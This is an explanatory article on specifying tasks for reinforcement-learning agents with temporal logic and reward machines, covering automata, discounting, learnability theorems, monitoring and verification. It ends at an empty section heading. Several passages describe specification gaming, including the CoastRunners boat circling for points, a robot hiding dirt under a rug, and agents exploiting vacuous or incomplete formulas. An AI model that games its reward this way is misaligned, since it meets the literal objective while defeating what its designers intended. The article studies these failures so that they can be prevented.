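# Temporal logic and reward machines for giving new tasks to trained agents

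## How a trained agent is given a task as a formula or a state machine

Temporal logic and reward machines are two formal languages for giving tasks to an artificial agent. A temporal logic formula states what must happen during a run, and in what order. A reward machine is a small diagram of states and arrows that tracks the run's progress and rewards the agent as it advances. Researchers have mostly used both to describe a single task and then train an agent on it. In more recent work, an agent that has already been trained receives a formula it has never seen and immediately attempts the task with the skills it has. A task written this way has one exact meaning, which a computer can check, but someone still has to write it and make sure it says what they mean.

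The agents are trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to maximize the total reward. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each such move. "Markov" means that the probabilities and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

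### Rewards that pay for the wrong thing

Suppose a designer wants an office robot to deliver coffee. To help it along, she gives it 1 point whenever it picks up a cup and 20 points for a delivery, which ends the run. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a robot can collect a point every second step by repeatedly stepping off the coffee machine's square and back on. After each pickup, the future cups are worth γ²/(1 − γ²), or about 9.26 points. Delivering to an office n steps away is worth 20 × 0.95ⁿ, which is 9.27 points at fifteen steps and 8.80 at sixteen. The best policy is therefore to deliver the coffee if the office is fifteen steps away, but to keep picking up cups forever if it is sixteen steps away.

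The designer wanted the same behaviour in both buildings, and only the floor plan differed. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) based its case for temporal logic on this point, arguing that rewards are an excellent way to control an agent but a poor way to specify behaviour independently of the environment.

The best-known case of a trained agent falling into such a trap, retold in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Researchers used the game's own score as the reward, and the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. Dharna and colleagues remark that rewarding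 an agent for items along a path looks sensible unless the items reappear.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, deliberately built an example of this problem. A robot on a five-by-five grid can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and its reward comes from a sensor that counts the squares where no dirt shows. Over 20 random layouts, a hand-written program that hid the dirt scored 24.0 and disposed of none of the four pieces, while one that used the bin scored 23.9 and disposed of 3.6 on average. A neural network trained on the sensor reading then covered two pieces, delivered none to the bin and scored 23. The network result comes from one agent on one fixed layout, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

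*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) defines a reward as misspecified when the best policy under it does worse on the designer's true objective than the best policy for that objective. The common remedy is to train an agent, watch what it does, edit the reward by hand and train again. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that this is slow and depends on expertise that many designers lack. Even a designer whose reward was well specified has to retrain the agent if she later wants it to do something else.

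### Propositions, labels and traces

Here, a specification is a task written in a formal language. It is built from atomic propositions, which are statements about the current situation that are either true or false. The coffee robot needs three: c for "the robot is at the coffee machine", o for "the robot is at the office" and k for "the robot is on the carpet". Being at the coffee machine counts as picking up a cup.

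The labelling function connects these letters to the environment by taking the current state and returning the set of propositions that are true in it. For example, {c} means the robot is at the coffee machine, and { } means none of the three facts holds. Applying the function at every step of a run produces a sequence of sets called the trace. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) gives an example on a grid. The agent starts on square (4, 6), steps left to the coffee machine at (3, 6), returns to (4, 6) and goes down two squares to the office at (4, 4). Its trace is { }, {c}, { }, { }, {o}.

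A specification can only refer to what the labels record. The trace above doesn't record speed or whether the coffee spilled. Any fault in the labels also carries over to the specification. If Osei's sensor supplied the proposition "this square is clean", it would be true of a square with dirt hidden under a rug, and a formula that used it would accept hiding the dirt, just as the numeric reward did. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers normally have to write the labelling function by hand for each environment, often with access to a simulator's internal state that a real robot would not have. Some researchers now train a model to produce the labels from camera images, but the model also makes errors.

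### Linear temporal logic

Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 for verifying computer programs, for example to prove that every request eventually gets an answer. Littman and colleagues trace the use of LTL for rewards that depend on a sequence of events to a 1996 paper by Bacchus and others.

An LTL formula combines atomic propositions using the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or), and operators that refer to later steps of the trace. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any formulas.

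| Operator | Read as | True at a given step when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next φ | φ is true at the following step |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true at this step or some later one, and φ is true at every step from this one up to, but excluding, that one |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ is true at this step or some later one |
| G φ | always φ | φ is true at this step and all later ones |

Two of the four operators would be enough, because F φ is shorthand for "true until φ" and G φ is shorthand for ¬F¬φ, which means that φ never fails. A run satisfies a formula when the formula is true at the first step of its trace. Operators can also be nested. F(c ∧ F o) requires coffee at some point and the office then or later, whereas F c ∧ F o requires both visits in either order. G F o requires the robot to be at the office infinitely often. F G o requires it to reach the office at some point and stay there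 forever.

A single run either satisfies a formula or doesn't, but environments and many policies involve chance. The usual measure of a policy is therefore its satisfaction probability, the probability that a run satisfies the formula. In *DeepLTL*, Jackermeier and Abate (2024) write this as the average, over runs of the policy, of a quantity that is 1 if the run satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. The goal is then to maximise this probability instead of a hand-written score.

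Standard LTL describes infinite traces. For tasks that end, many researchers use LTLf, the version for finite traces, which Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi set out in 2013. The operators keep their meanings, except that the trace has a last step. An "eventually" condition must come true by that step, an "always" condition must hold through it, and "next" is false there because no next step exists. This can greatly change what a formula requires. On a finite trace, G F o requires only that the robot be at the office at the last step, because no later visit can satisfy F o there.

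Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces yes-or-no propositions with thresholds on measured quantities and adds time limits to the operators, as in "within ten seconds the gripper comes within five centimetres of the cup, and its speed stays below half a metre per second throughout". It can also return a number for the margin by which a run meets or misses the requirement. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016) used such a number, computed from a closely related logic, directly as the reward for training robots.

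### The coffee task as a machine

Take the instruction "fetch coffee, then reach the office, keeping off the carpet until done". In LTL it becomes

¬k U (c ∧ (¬k U o)).

The inner part, ¬k U o, means "no carpet until the office". The whole formula requires the robot to stay off the carpet until it reaches the coffee machine and, from that moment, to stay off the carpet until it reaches the office. We assume that at most one of the three propositions is true at a time, so only four labels can occur: { }, {c}, {o} and {k}.

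A computer can translate such a formula into an automaton, a finite state machine that reads the trace one label at a time. The automaton for this formula needs four states. In *Start*, the robot has no coffee yet. In *Carrying*, it has coffee and has broken no rule. In *Done*, the task is complete, and in *Failed*, the robot can no longer succeed. In the table below, each row is a current state, each column is a label, and each cell gives the next state after the automaton reads that label.

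| Current state | { } | {c} | {o} | {k} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Start | Carrying | Start | Failed |
| Carrying | Carrying | Carrying | Done | Failed |
| Done | Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Attaching a reward to every transition turns the automaton into a reward machine. The move from Carrying to Done gives a reward of 1, and the other fifteen transitions give 0. The run on the grid, with trace { }, {c}, { }, { }, {o}, takes the reward machine from Start to Start, Carrying, Carrying, Carrying and Done, with rewards 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. If a robot cuts across the carpet, with trace { }, {c}, {k}, {o}, the reward machine goes to Start, Carrying, Failed and Failed, and the robot gets no reward even though it delivered the coffee. A robot that visits the office before the coffee machine ends in Carrying. It has not failed, but it gets no reward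 until it goes back to the office.

*Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced reward machines. Learning algorithms usually treat the reward as a black box that returns a number. The researchers observed that somebody has to program the reward, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the learner. Their main example was an office grid with a coffee machine and decorations that the robot breaks if it steps on them.

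In the 2018 version of that example, the machine's final arrow fires whenever the robot carrying coffee reaches the office, so breaking a decoration at that moment carries no penalty. In the later account by Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), *Reward Machines*, the same arrow also requires that no decoration break. The LTL formula above agrees with the 2018 version, because "until" does not require the robot to be off the carpet at the step where o becomes true. The stricter rule requires ¬k U (o ∧ ¬k) for the inner part. The two versions are equivalent here because only one proposition is assumed to hold at a time, but they would differ if the office floor were carpeted.

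In its general form, a reward machine consists of a finite set of states, including an initial state and possibly some terminal ones, a function that gives the next state for each state and label, and a function that gives the reward. A machine with a single state can express any ordinary Markov reward. With more states, a machine can express sequences, loops and conditions, and can distinguish between histories in any way that a finite set of regular expressions can. It cannot count without limit, so no reward machine can base its reward on the total number of times the robot has visited a square.

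A reward machine can score how well an agent behaves, while a formula that is only true or false cannot. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) describes a robot that must bring both mail and coffee, preferably mail first so that the coffee stays hot. A logical condition requires both deliveries, and the rewards on the machine's transitions express the preferred order. Formulas and reward machines otherwise overlap a good deal, since programs can translate specifications in several formal languages, including LTL, into reward machines.

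### Memory from the pair of states

The run on the grid passes over square (4, 6) twice. The correct move is left, towards the coffee, on the first visit and down, towards the office, on the second. A policy that depends only on the robot's position must treat both visits alike, so it cannot do the task reliably. The reward for arriving at (4, 4) is likewise 1 or 0 depending on what happened earlier, which breaks the Markov assumption.

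The remedy is to give the policy a pair, the environment's state and the machine's state. At ((4, 6), Start) it can go left, and at ((4, 6), Carrying) it can go down. The machine's state condenses the history to one of four values, which is exactly as much as the coffee task requires. Giving the policy its whole history would be wasteful, because nearly all of it is irrelevant to the task. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that a reward that depends on history when seen from the environment's states alone is Markov over the pairs, so standard learning algorithms apply again.

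Pairing the environment's states with the machine's states makes the set of states larger. A grid of 100 squares and a machine of four states give 400 pairs. But the software doesn't have to construct this larger process, usually called the product. As Jackermeier and Abate explain, it keeps track of the machine's current state and updates it from the labels after each step.

### Tasks that never end

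The coffee task is finite-horizon, meaning it is complete at some point. Other tasks must be kept up indefinitely, so their automata need a different rule for success. The standard choice is the Büchi automaton, in which some states are accepting and a run succeeds if it visits accepting states infinitely often.

Suppose the robot must keep supplying the office without ever touching the carpet. The formula is G F c ∧ G F o ∧ G ¬k, and four states are again enough.

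- In *Need coffee*, the label {c} leads to *Need office*.
- In *Need office*, the label {o} leads to *Round complete*, the only accepting state.
- In *Round complete*, the label {c} leads straight to *Need office*, and an empty label or {o} leads back to *Need coffee*.
- In all three, {k} leads to *Failed*, which has no way out. Any label not listed leaves the state as it is.

A robot that makes a thousand rounds and then stops has not satisfied the formula, even though it has visited the accepting state a thousand times, because the Büchi rule requires infinitely many visits. An observer can see the robot fail if it steps on the carpet, but no finite part of the run can confirm that it succeeded. The Büchi rule also works unchanged for the original coffee task, since a run that reaches Done stays there and so visits it infinitely often.

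"Reach the office and eventually stay there", F G o, is harder because the trace so far doesn't show whether the current visit is the final one. Jackermeier and Abate handle this with a type of Büchi automaton that has a jump, a transition that reads no label. The policy can take the jump as an extra action, which moves the automaton into a part that accepts only if the agent stays in the office from then on. The policy therefore chooses when to commit, and if the agent later leaves the office, the run is rejected. Every LTL formula has an automaton of this kind that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it.

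Reward machines express tasks that never end more simply, by having no terminal state. In one of the 2018 examples, a robot patrols four marked places, A, B, C and D. The machine is a loop of four states that gives a reward of 1 each time the robot completes the round.

### From one fixed task to new ones

Most methods that combine formal specifications with reinforcement learning train a policy for one fixed specification, according to *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026). The formula or machine replaces the hand-written reward, and a different task requires more training. The 2018 reward machine algorithm could learn several tasks together. It kept a separate table of estimated action values for each machine state, thirteen in all for three office tasks. Each step of experience updated all thirteen tables, so a robot that happened to reach the office while practising its patrol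 also learned something about delivering coffee. But someone had to supply the three machines beforehand, and a fourth would add new states with no estimated values.

To get past this, researchers make the task an input to the policy and vary it during training. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert et al., 2025) trains one policy on randomly generated reward machines of one to five steps, such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square", in randomly generated rooms. A graph neural network encodes each machine for the policy, whatever the machine's shape. Random generation also produces many tasks that are well formed but impossible, such as opening a red door in a room without doors.

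Training on varied tasks also aims at zero-shot execution, in which the agent attempts a task it never saw in training, with no further learning. *Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026) describes the goal as a single policy that can carry out arbitrary LTL instructions. The formula is new, but the propositions, the labelling function and the general kind of environment are normally the same as in training. A robot that has practised with c, o and k can attempt ¬c U o, "reach the office without passing the coffee machine", without more training. A task about mail would generally require a new proposition and practice at making it true.

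When the task is fixed, the policy can learn separate responses for each state of the task's automaton. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* that the automaton of a new formula has states the policy has never encountered, so the policy needs a description of them that it can already interpret.

In Jackermeier and Abate's method, the agent trains on sequences of short goals, each of which names labels to reach and labels to avoid on the way. Given a new formula, a program builds the automaton and searches it for paths from the current state to an accepting state that the run can keep revisiting. Each arrow on a path yields one reach-avoid subgoal. For the coffee formula, the subgoals are to reach c while avoiding k, then to reach o while avoiding k. As the policy acts on this list, the labelling function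 determines what has become true, the automaton changes state, and the program looks up the remaining subgoals. If a formula allows several paths, the choice depends on the agent's learned estimates of success. Other methods give the policy only the current subgoal, or the structure of the formula itself.

In a conference presentation of *DeepLTL*, Jackermeier and Abate (2025) described natural language as an intuitive way to give an agent tasks, but also as ambiguous and difficult to assess. They called formal specifications precise, easy to verify and explicit in structure, and listed one possible drawback, "Difficult to formulate (?)". They judged formal specifications well suited to cases where correctness is crucial, such as safety-critical settings.

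The instruction "Bring coffee to the office and keep off the carpet" leaves open whether the robot may cross the carpet on its way home. The formula ¬k U (c ∧ (¬k U o)) allows it, while F(c ∧ F o) ∧ G ¬k never does. A program can check from the trace whether a robot has broken either rule, but it can't determine from the formula alone which of the two the author intended. People do get such formulas wrong, and the question mark on the slide is about how often.

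## What can be proved and checked about a formal task

Researchers have proved theorems about formal tasks, including what each language can express and how reliably an agent can learn to satisfy a formula. Programs can also check an individual formula, or a policy that is supposed to satisfy it. Most of the theorems assume a finite number of states and actions, but many agents that accept new formulas use neural networks and work with continuous positions or camera images. The theorems show where problems arise for these agents but guarantee little about them.

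### What each language can express

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) show in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* that an ordinary reward can fail for lack of memory. In their example, a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. At home, the car can stay or drive to the station, and from the station it drives back. The designer assigns a reward to each move and judges the car by its average reward per step over an endless run. Whatever the rewards, a car that visits once and then stays at home has the same average as a car that never leaves, because a single trip does not change an average over infinitely many steps. This is true even if the designer knows every transition probability.

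A reward machine solves the problem with three states, which record whether the agent has visited the petrol station never, once or more than once. It gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent spends at home after exactly one visit. In LTL, the task is ¬p U (p ∧ X G ¬p), where p means "at the petrol station".

The same task also shows that LTL can express an objective that a reward machine with discounted rewards can't. Suppose that after its visit the car goes back to the station with probability α at each step. The car satisfies the formula with probability 1 if α is 0, but with probability 0 if α is even slightly above 0, because it will then eventually return. Discounted rewards can't reproduce this jump, because they depend almost entirely on the early steps, which a tiny change in α barely affects. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*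 (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) proves this with a similar example, in which an agent must never enter a certain state.

Designers don't always want this jump. If α is one in a billion and each step takes one second, the car would stay away from the station for about 30 years on average, yet it would get the same LTL score as a car that goes straight back. A formula is also only true or false, so it can't rank three policies as good, acceptable and bad when neither the environment nor the policies involve chance. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating objectives and found that reward machines, LTL and long-run average rewards can each express a ranking of policies that the other two cannot.

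They compare rankings of all policies because training often falls short of the best one. Le and colleagues instead consider only the best policies, and prove that every LTL task has a reward machine whose best policies, judged by long-run average reward, also maximise the probability of satisfying the task. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes reward machines as less expressive than LTL because they cannot express conditions on infinite sequences. The two claims differ mainly because they rest on different ways of adding up rewards.

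The machine in that proof reads the environment's states and actions, so it has to be built for a particular environment. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that a machine reading only labels can't work for G F o, "at the office infinitely often". Such a machine must reward a robot that is always at the office more than one that is never there. It will then also give more reward, on average, to a robot that has a probability just below 1 of staying at the office permanently than to a robot that is certain to keep returning but does so very rarely, even though the second robot is more likely to satisfy the formula.

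For tasks that end, the gap largely closes. *Skill Machines* (2022) notes that LTLf formulas can be converted into reward machines that give a reward of 1 on accepting transitions and 0 elsewhere. Standard reward machines still cannot count without limit. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) addresses this by building reward machines on a monitoring language with its own memory.

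### How discounting changes the best policy

Most agents learn from discounted rewards, and discounting can change which policy is best. Suppose the coffee robot receives a reward of 1 on delivery and the discount factor is 0.99. A policy that succeeds with probability 0.9 in 10 steps scores 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.81. One that always succeeds but takes 100 steps scores 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Maximising the discounted reward therefore selects the faster policy, even though it fails one run in ten.

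Raising the discount factor to 0.999 reverses this ranking, with the safe route scoring about 0.90 and the other about 0.89. A longer safe route would reverse it again. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward machine works for "eventually" in every environment. The designer has to choose the machine and the discount factor before knowing the transition probabilities, and for any choice, some probabilities make the safe route too slow. The proof covers rewards that depend on the whole history, so a larger machine wouldn't help.

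For tasks that never end, even a discount factor very close to 1 may not help. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) describes an agent that must visit an accepting state of its automaton infinitely often and gets 1 for each visit. Action A always leads to a loop with a visit every second step. Action B leads with probability p to a loop with a visit at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. If p = 0.6 and γ = 0.99, A is worth 1/(1 − γ²), or about 50, and B is worth 0.6/(1 − γ) = 60. The agent therefore chooses B, accepting a 40 percent risk of failure to get more frequent visits, although the formula doesn't require them to be frequent. As γ approaches 1, B's advantage grows slightly, to 20 percent.

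Their remedy, eventual discounting, applies the discount only after a visit to an accepting state. The first visit is worth 1, the second γ, the third γ², and so on, no matter how long the agent takes between visits. Every successful run is therefore worth 1/(1 − γ). In the example, A is worth 100 and B is worth 60, in proportion to their satisfaction probabilities of 1 and 0.6.

Some error remains because a run can visit accepting states several times and still fail, and those visits earn reward. Voloshin and colleagues prove that the best policy under eventual discounting falls short of the highest possible satisfaction probability by at most

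2 log(1/γ) × O,

where log is the natural logarithm and O is the expected number of accepting visits on a run that fails, for whichever policy makes this number largest. If γ = 0.99 and O = 5, the loss is at most 2 × 0.01005 × 5, or about 0.10. With γ = 0.999 it is at most 0.01. For the coffee task O is 0, since a run that reaches Done has succeeded, and there is no loss at all. The bound is much weaker for the robot that must keep supplying the office without touching the carpet. If some policy completes 50 rounds on average before stepping on the carpet, the bound with γ = 0.99 is just over 1 and gives no information.

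Jackermeier and Abate extend the bound to a policy that takes the formula as input. The extended bound limits the average loss over a distribution of formulas, so the loss on one particular formula could be much larger. In their main method they nevertheless discount every step, because eventual discounting gives the same score to a robot that reaches the office in ten steps and one that takes a million. They would rather give up a little reliability than accept such delays. Both versions of the bound apply to the best policy for a given reward, which training may not find.

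### How much experience is enough

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, asked whether any amount of training can guarantee a nearly optimal policy. They used the PAC ("probably approximately correct") standard. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm must return a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps it needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. Some algorithms meet this standard for ordinary discounted rewards. For LTL, Yang and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet it only for finitary formulas, whose truth is always settled within some fixed number of steps.

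A very small environment shows why. An agent faces two buttons. Each press of one button takes it to the goal with probability p, and each press of the other takes it to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The agent doesn't know which button is which, so until something happens it can only guess, and if it keeps pressing the wrong button it will never reach a goal that the right one is certain to reach eventually. To keep the chance of a wrong choice below δ, it needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) presses. For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 presses if p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The number of states and actions is the same in both cases, so an algorithm given only those numbers can't determine when to stop.

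A deadline removes the problem. If the agent must reach the goal within 100 steps and p is one in a million, even the right button succeeds only about once in 10,000 attempts, so a wrong guess barely lowers the chance of success. "At the office within 100 steps" is finitary, whereas F o, G ¬k and the coffee formula are not. Switching to LTLf doesn't help unless the length of the run also has a fixed limit. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* that an LTLf task amounts to reaching a target state, which is the two-button problem again.

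Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms on the two-button environment, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90 percent chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell. Alur and colleagues independently proved the impossibility result for plain "eventually" and "always" tasks.

Later work avoids the result by making stronger assumptions or giving weaker guarantees. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) assumes that the user knows the environment's recurrence time, roughly how long a run must last before one can tell from it what will happen for ever. Given that number, the paper's algorithm meets the PAC standard for all LTL formulas. A user who knows only the smallest transition probability can calculate an upper limit for the recurrence time, but the limit can be enormous.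 For ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.05, it is about 740 billion steps.

Another approach has no fixed training budget. Le and colleagues proved that an algorithm can approach the best satisfaction probability in the limit by solving a series of discounted problems with discount factors ever closer to 1. Palasamudram and colleagues work with the transition probabilities directly. At stage k, their algorithm assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ, and it sets ε and δ to 1/2ᵏ. It runs enough simulations for those values, then keeps a lower and an upper bound on the chance of success from each state. Any probability it hasn't accounted for counts as failure in the lower bound and success in the upper bound. Eventually the assumption becomes true and ε becomes smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best. With probability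 1, every policy from some stage onwards is exactly optimal. But that stage depends on the unknown probabilities, so a user can't tell whether training has reached it.

A third option is to change the objective. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) builds reward machines for a version of LTL with discounting inside the operators. This version is easier to learn but means something different. Many other methods use a reward that agrees with LTL only as some parameter approaches a value it never reaches. The translation into rewards can also contain mistakes. According to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), Hahn and others found counterexamples in 2019 to an early translation that Sadigh and others published in 2014.

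### Checking a formula before a run

Several useful checks need only the formula. One is whether the formula is satisfiable, meaning that at least one trace satisfies it. A program can decide this by building the automaton and searching for a path to an accepting state that can be revisited forever. An unsatisfiable formula contradicts itself, so no agent can learn to satisfy it.

The satisfiability check also needs facts about the world. G F c ∧ F G o requires the robot to visit the coffee machine infinitely often and, from some point on, never to leave the office. As pure logic, this is satisfiable, since nothing in the formula prevents c and o from being true together. Adding G ¬(c ∧ o), which states that the robot can't be in both places at once, makes it unsatisfiable. The result also depends on whether traces are finite or infinite. G X ¬k, "at every step, the next step is off the carpet",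 is easy to satisfy on an infinite trace but impossible in LTLf, because the last step of a finite trace has no next step.

Two formulas are equivalent if the same traces satisfy both. To test this, a program searches for a trace that satisfies one and violates the other. For the two carpet rules in the previous section, ¬k U (c ∧ (¬k U o)) and F(c ∧ F o) ∧ G ¬k, it would find the trace {c}, {o}, {k}, followed by empty labels. This is the walk home over the carpet, which only the first rule allows. The author then only has to decide whether that walk is acceptable, which is easier than comparing the formulas by eye.

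Vacuous satisfaction is harder to notice because the formula contains no contradiction. G(c → F o), where the arrow stands for "if … then", means "whenever the robot has been at the coffee machine, it later reaches the office". A robot that never fetches coffee satisfies this formula. A program can detect the problem by checking whether the formula is still satisfiable together with G ¬c, which rules out coffee. Adding F c, "fetch coffee at some point", prevents vacuous satisfaction.

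In ordinary program verification, a formula that can be satisfied vacuously mostly gives false reassurance, but a trained agent may exploit it. If the robot drops the coffee on 5 percent of trips and then can't reach the office, fetching coffee once satisfies G(c → F o) with probability 0.95, while staying away from the coffee machine satisfies it with probability 1. An agent that maximises satisfaction probability will therefore learn not to fetch coffee.

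A satisfiable formula can still be impossible to carry out in a particular building, for example if the only way to the coffee machine crosses the carpet. A task is realizable there if some policy could succeed. For the coffee task, a program can check this by searching the 400 pairs of square and automaton state, using a general procedure that Palasamudram and colleagues describe. The program first finds all the pairs from which some policy succeeds with probability 1, then computes the highest probability of reaching one of them from the start. The first step needs only a map of which transitions are possible, but the second also needs their probabilities.

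This check determines what the best possible policy could do, which may be far more than a given agent can achieve with its trained skills. It also requires a model of the environment, and agents trained on camera images seldom have a complete one.

### Monitoring a run

During a run, the automaton can serve as a monitor. In the coffee task, it reports success when it reaches Done and failure when it reaches Failed. Until then, the outcome is undecided. How much a monitor can determine depends on the formula.

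| Task | Can a finite run confirm success? | Can a finite run confirm failure? |
|---|---|---|
| F o | Yes, at the first visit to the office | No |
| G ¬k | No | Yes, at the first step on the carpet |
| G F o | No | No |
| ¬k U (c ∧ (¬k U o)) | Yes, on delivery | Only if the robot steps on the carpet too early |
| Office within 100 steps | Yes | Yes, when the time runs out |

A finite run cannot refute "eventually reach the office", because the agent may reach it at the next step, or confirm "always avoid the carpet", because the agent may step onto it next. Yang and colleagues use the standard terms "guarantee" for formulas whose success can always be confirmed within a finite run and "safety" for formulas whose failure can always be detected within one. Finitary formulas belong to both classes, so the formulas that an agent can learn with a PAC guarantee are also the ones that a monitor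 can always decide within a finite run.

For the others, a monitor may leave a run undecided even though the run can no longer succeed. If the robot's battery dies while it is carrying coffee, the automaton stays in Carrying indefinitely, because no label describes the battery and, as far as the labels show, the robot could still reach the office. A deadline would let the monitor report the delay as a failure. Even then, a monitor of this kind detects a violation only after the robot has committed it.

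### Checking a trained policy

The simplest way to check a trained policy is to run it many times and count the successes. Suppose it succeeds in all 512 of 512 runs. If its true failure rate is f, the probability of this result is (1 − f)⁵¹², which drops to 5 percent when f is about 0.006. So at 95 percent confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent, or six failures in every 1,000 runs.

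More precise estimates take many more runs. Perez and colleagues use a standard inequality that gives ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs for an estimate within ε of the true value with probability 1 − δ. A margin of one percentage point with 95 percent confidence takes about 18,400 runs. Each run of a task that never ends also has to be cut off, and Perez and colleagues show that doing so after the recurrence time adds at most another ε to the error. If the recurrence time is unknown, the count measures only how the agent behaved up to the cut-off.

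These figures assume that the test runs are independent and resemble those in actual use. They also apply to only one formula. An agent that accepts any new formula can't be tested on all of them in advance, and a high average over a set of test tasks doesn't imply a high success rate on the next task. Since the agent needs no further training, the operator can test each new formula in a simulator, if one is available, before running it on the real robot.

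Formal verification aims for certainty, which is straightforward to achieve in a small environment with known transition probabilities, even when the policy is a neural network. A program evaluates the network at each of the 400 pairs of square and automaton state to calculate the probability of moving from each pair to every other. It then solves a system of linear equations to find the exact probability that the agent satisfies the task specification.

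A network that reads continuous positions has infinitely many inputs, so verification tools work with sets of them. A tool begins with a region that contains every possible starting position. It computes a set that includes every action the network could take from there, then uses a model of the environment to find a region that includes every position the robot could reach next, and repeats. If none of these regions touches the carpet, the robot is certain to stay off it for that number of steps. Each region is a little larger than necessary and the excess builds up, so after many steps the tool may be unable to rule out a violation that could never happen.

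The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) cites several tools of this general kind, including NNV, which verifies neural networks and physical systems that contain them. The survey also cites a 2020 method by Tran, Bak and others for convolutional networks, which are often used to process images. Verifying a whole control system is much harder than verifying one response of its network. If the policy acts on camera images, verifying the whole system would require a model of every image the camera could produce at each position.

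A region-by-region calculation can check "off the carpet for the next 50 steps" but not, by itself, "always" or an "eventually" with no deadline. For these, a proof can use a certificate, such as a function of the robot's state that can't go below zero and falls by at least a fixed amount at every step until the robot reaches the goal. The verifier must show that the certificate's condition holds throughout the relevant region, which takes a lot of computation when there are many measured quantities. A new formula changes the automaton and the input to the policy, so the proof generally has to be redone for each task.

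### Missing requirements and wrong labels

All these checks take the formula and the labels as given. The coffee formula, for instance, doesn't mention people. A robot that pushes someone aside to reach the office satisfies it, and a robot trained with discounted rewards has a reason to do so if this saves time. The formula is still satisfiable and not vacuous, the monitor reports success, and 512 such deliveries would all count as successes. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* calls this kind of failure specification gaming, in which an agent meets the literal specification but not the intended one. An equivalence check could reveal the omission only if someone had already written a second formula with the missing requirement.

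A faulty labelling function can corrupt the evidence in a similar way. Suppose it wrongly reports "at the office" with probability 1 in 1,000 at each step. A robot that wanders with its coffee for 1,000 steps then has a 63 percent chance of at least one false report. A single false report moves the automaton to Done, which it never leaves. A false report of carpet instead moves the automaton to Failed, however well the robot behaves.

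Consistent labelling errors are harder to detect than random ones, which may show up as odd results. If the labelling function never recognises one particular rug as carpet, the agent can learn to walk across it, the monitor will raise no alarm, and a test that uses the same labels will record a perfect score. Repeating the test won't reveal the mistake. Someone has to compare the labels with what is there, either by inspecting a sample of runs or by using a separate sensor that doesn't make the same error.

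## Experiments with agents that combine separately learned skills

Most experiments with new formulas assume that the labels are correct and test whether a trained agent can carry out the task. One approach trains the agent only on simple goals, such as reaching the coffee machine, and uses a program to combine the learned skills for longer tasks. The program translates the new formula into an automaton or reward machine and finds a path through it to a state that marks success. Each transition on the path occurs when some condition becomes true. The agent runs a skill for that condition until the automaton or reward machine changes state, then runs the skill for the next transition.

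The path for the coffee formula is Start, Carrying, Done. If nothing were forbidden, two skills would be enough: going to the coffee machine and going to the office. But a skill trained only to reach the coffee machine takes the shortest route, even if it crosses the carpet. The methods differ mainly in how they obtain a skill that reaches one thing while avoiding another, and in how far ahead they plan when choosing what to do first.

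### Combining skills with "and", "or" and "not"

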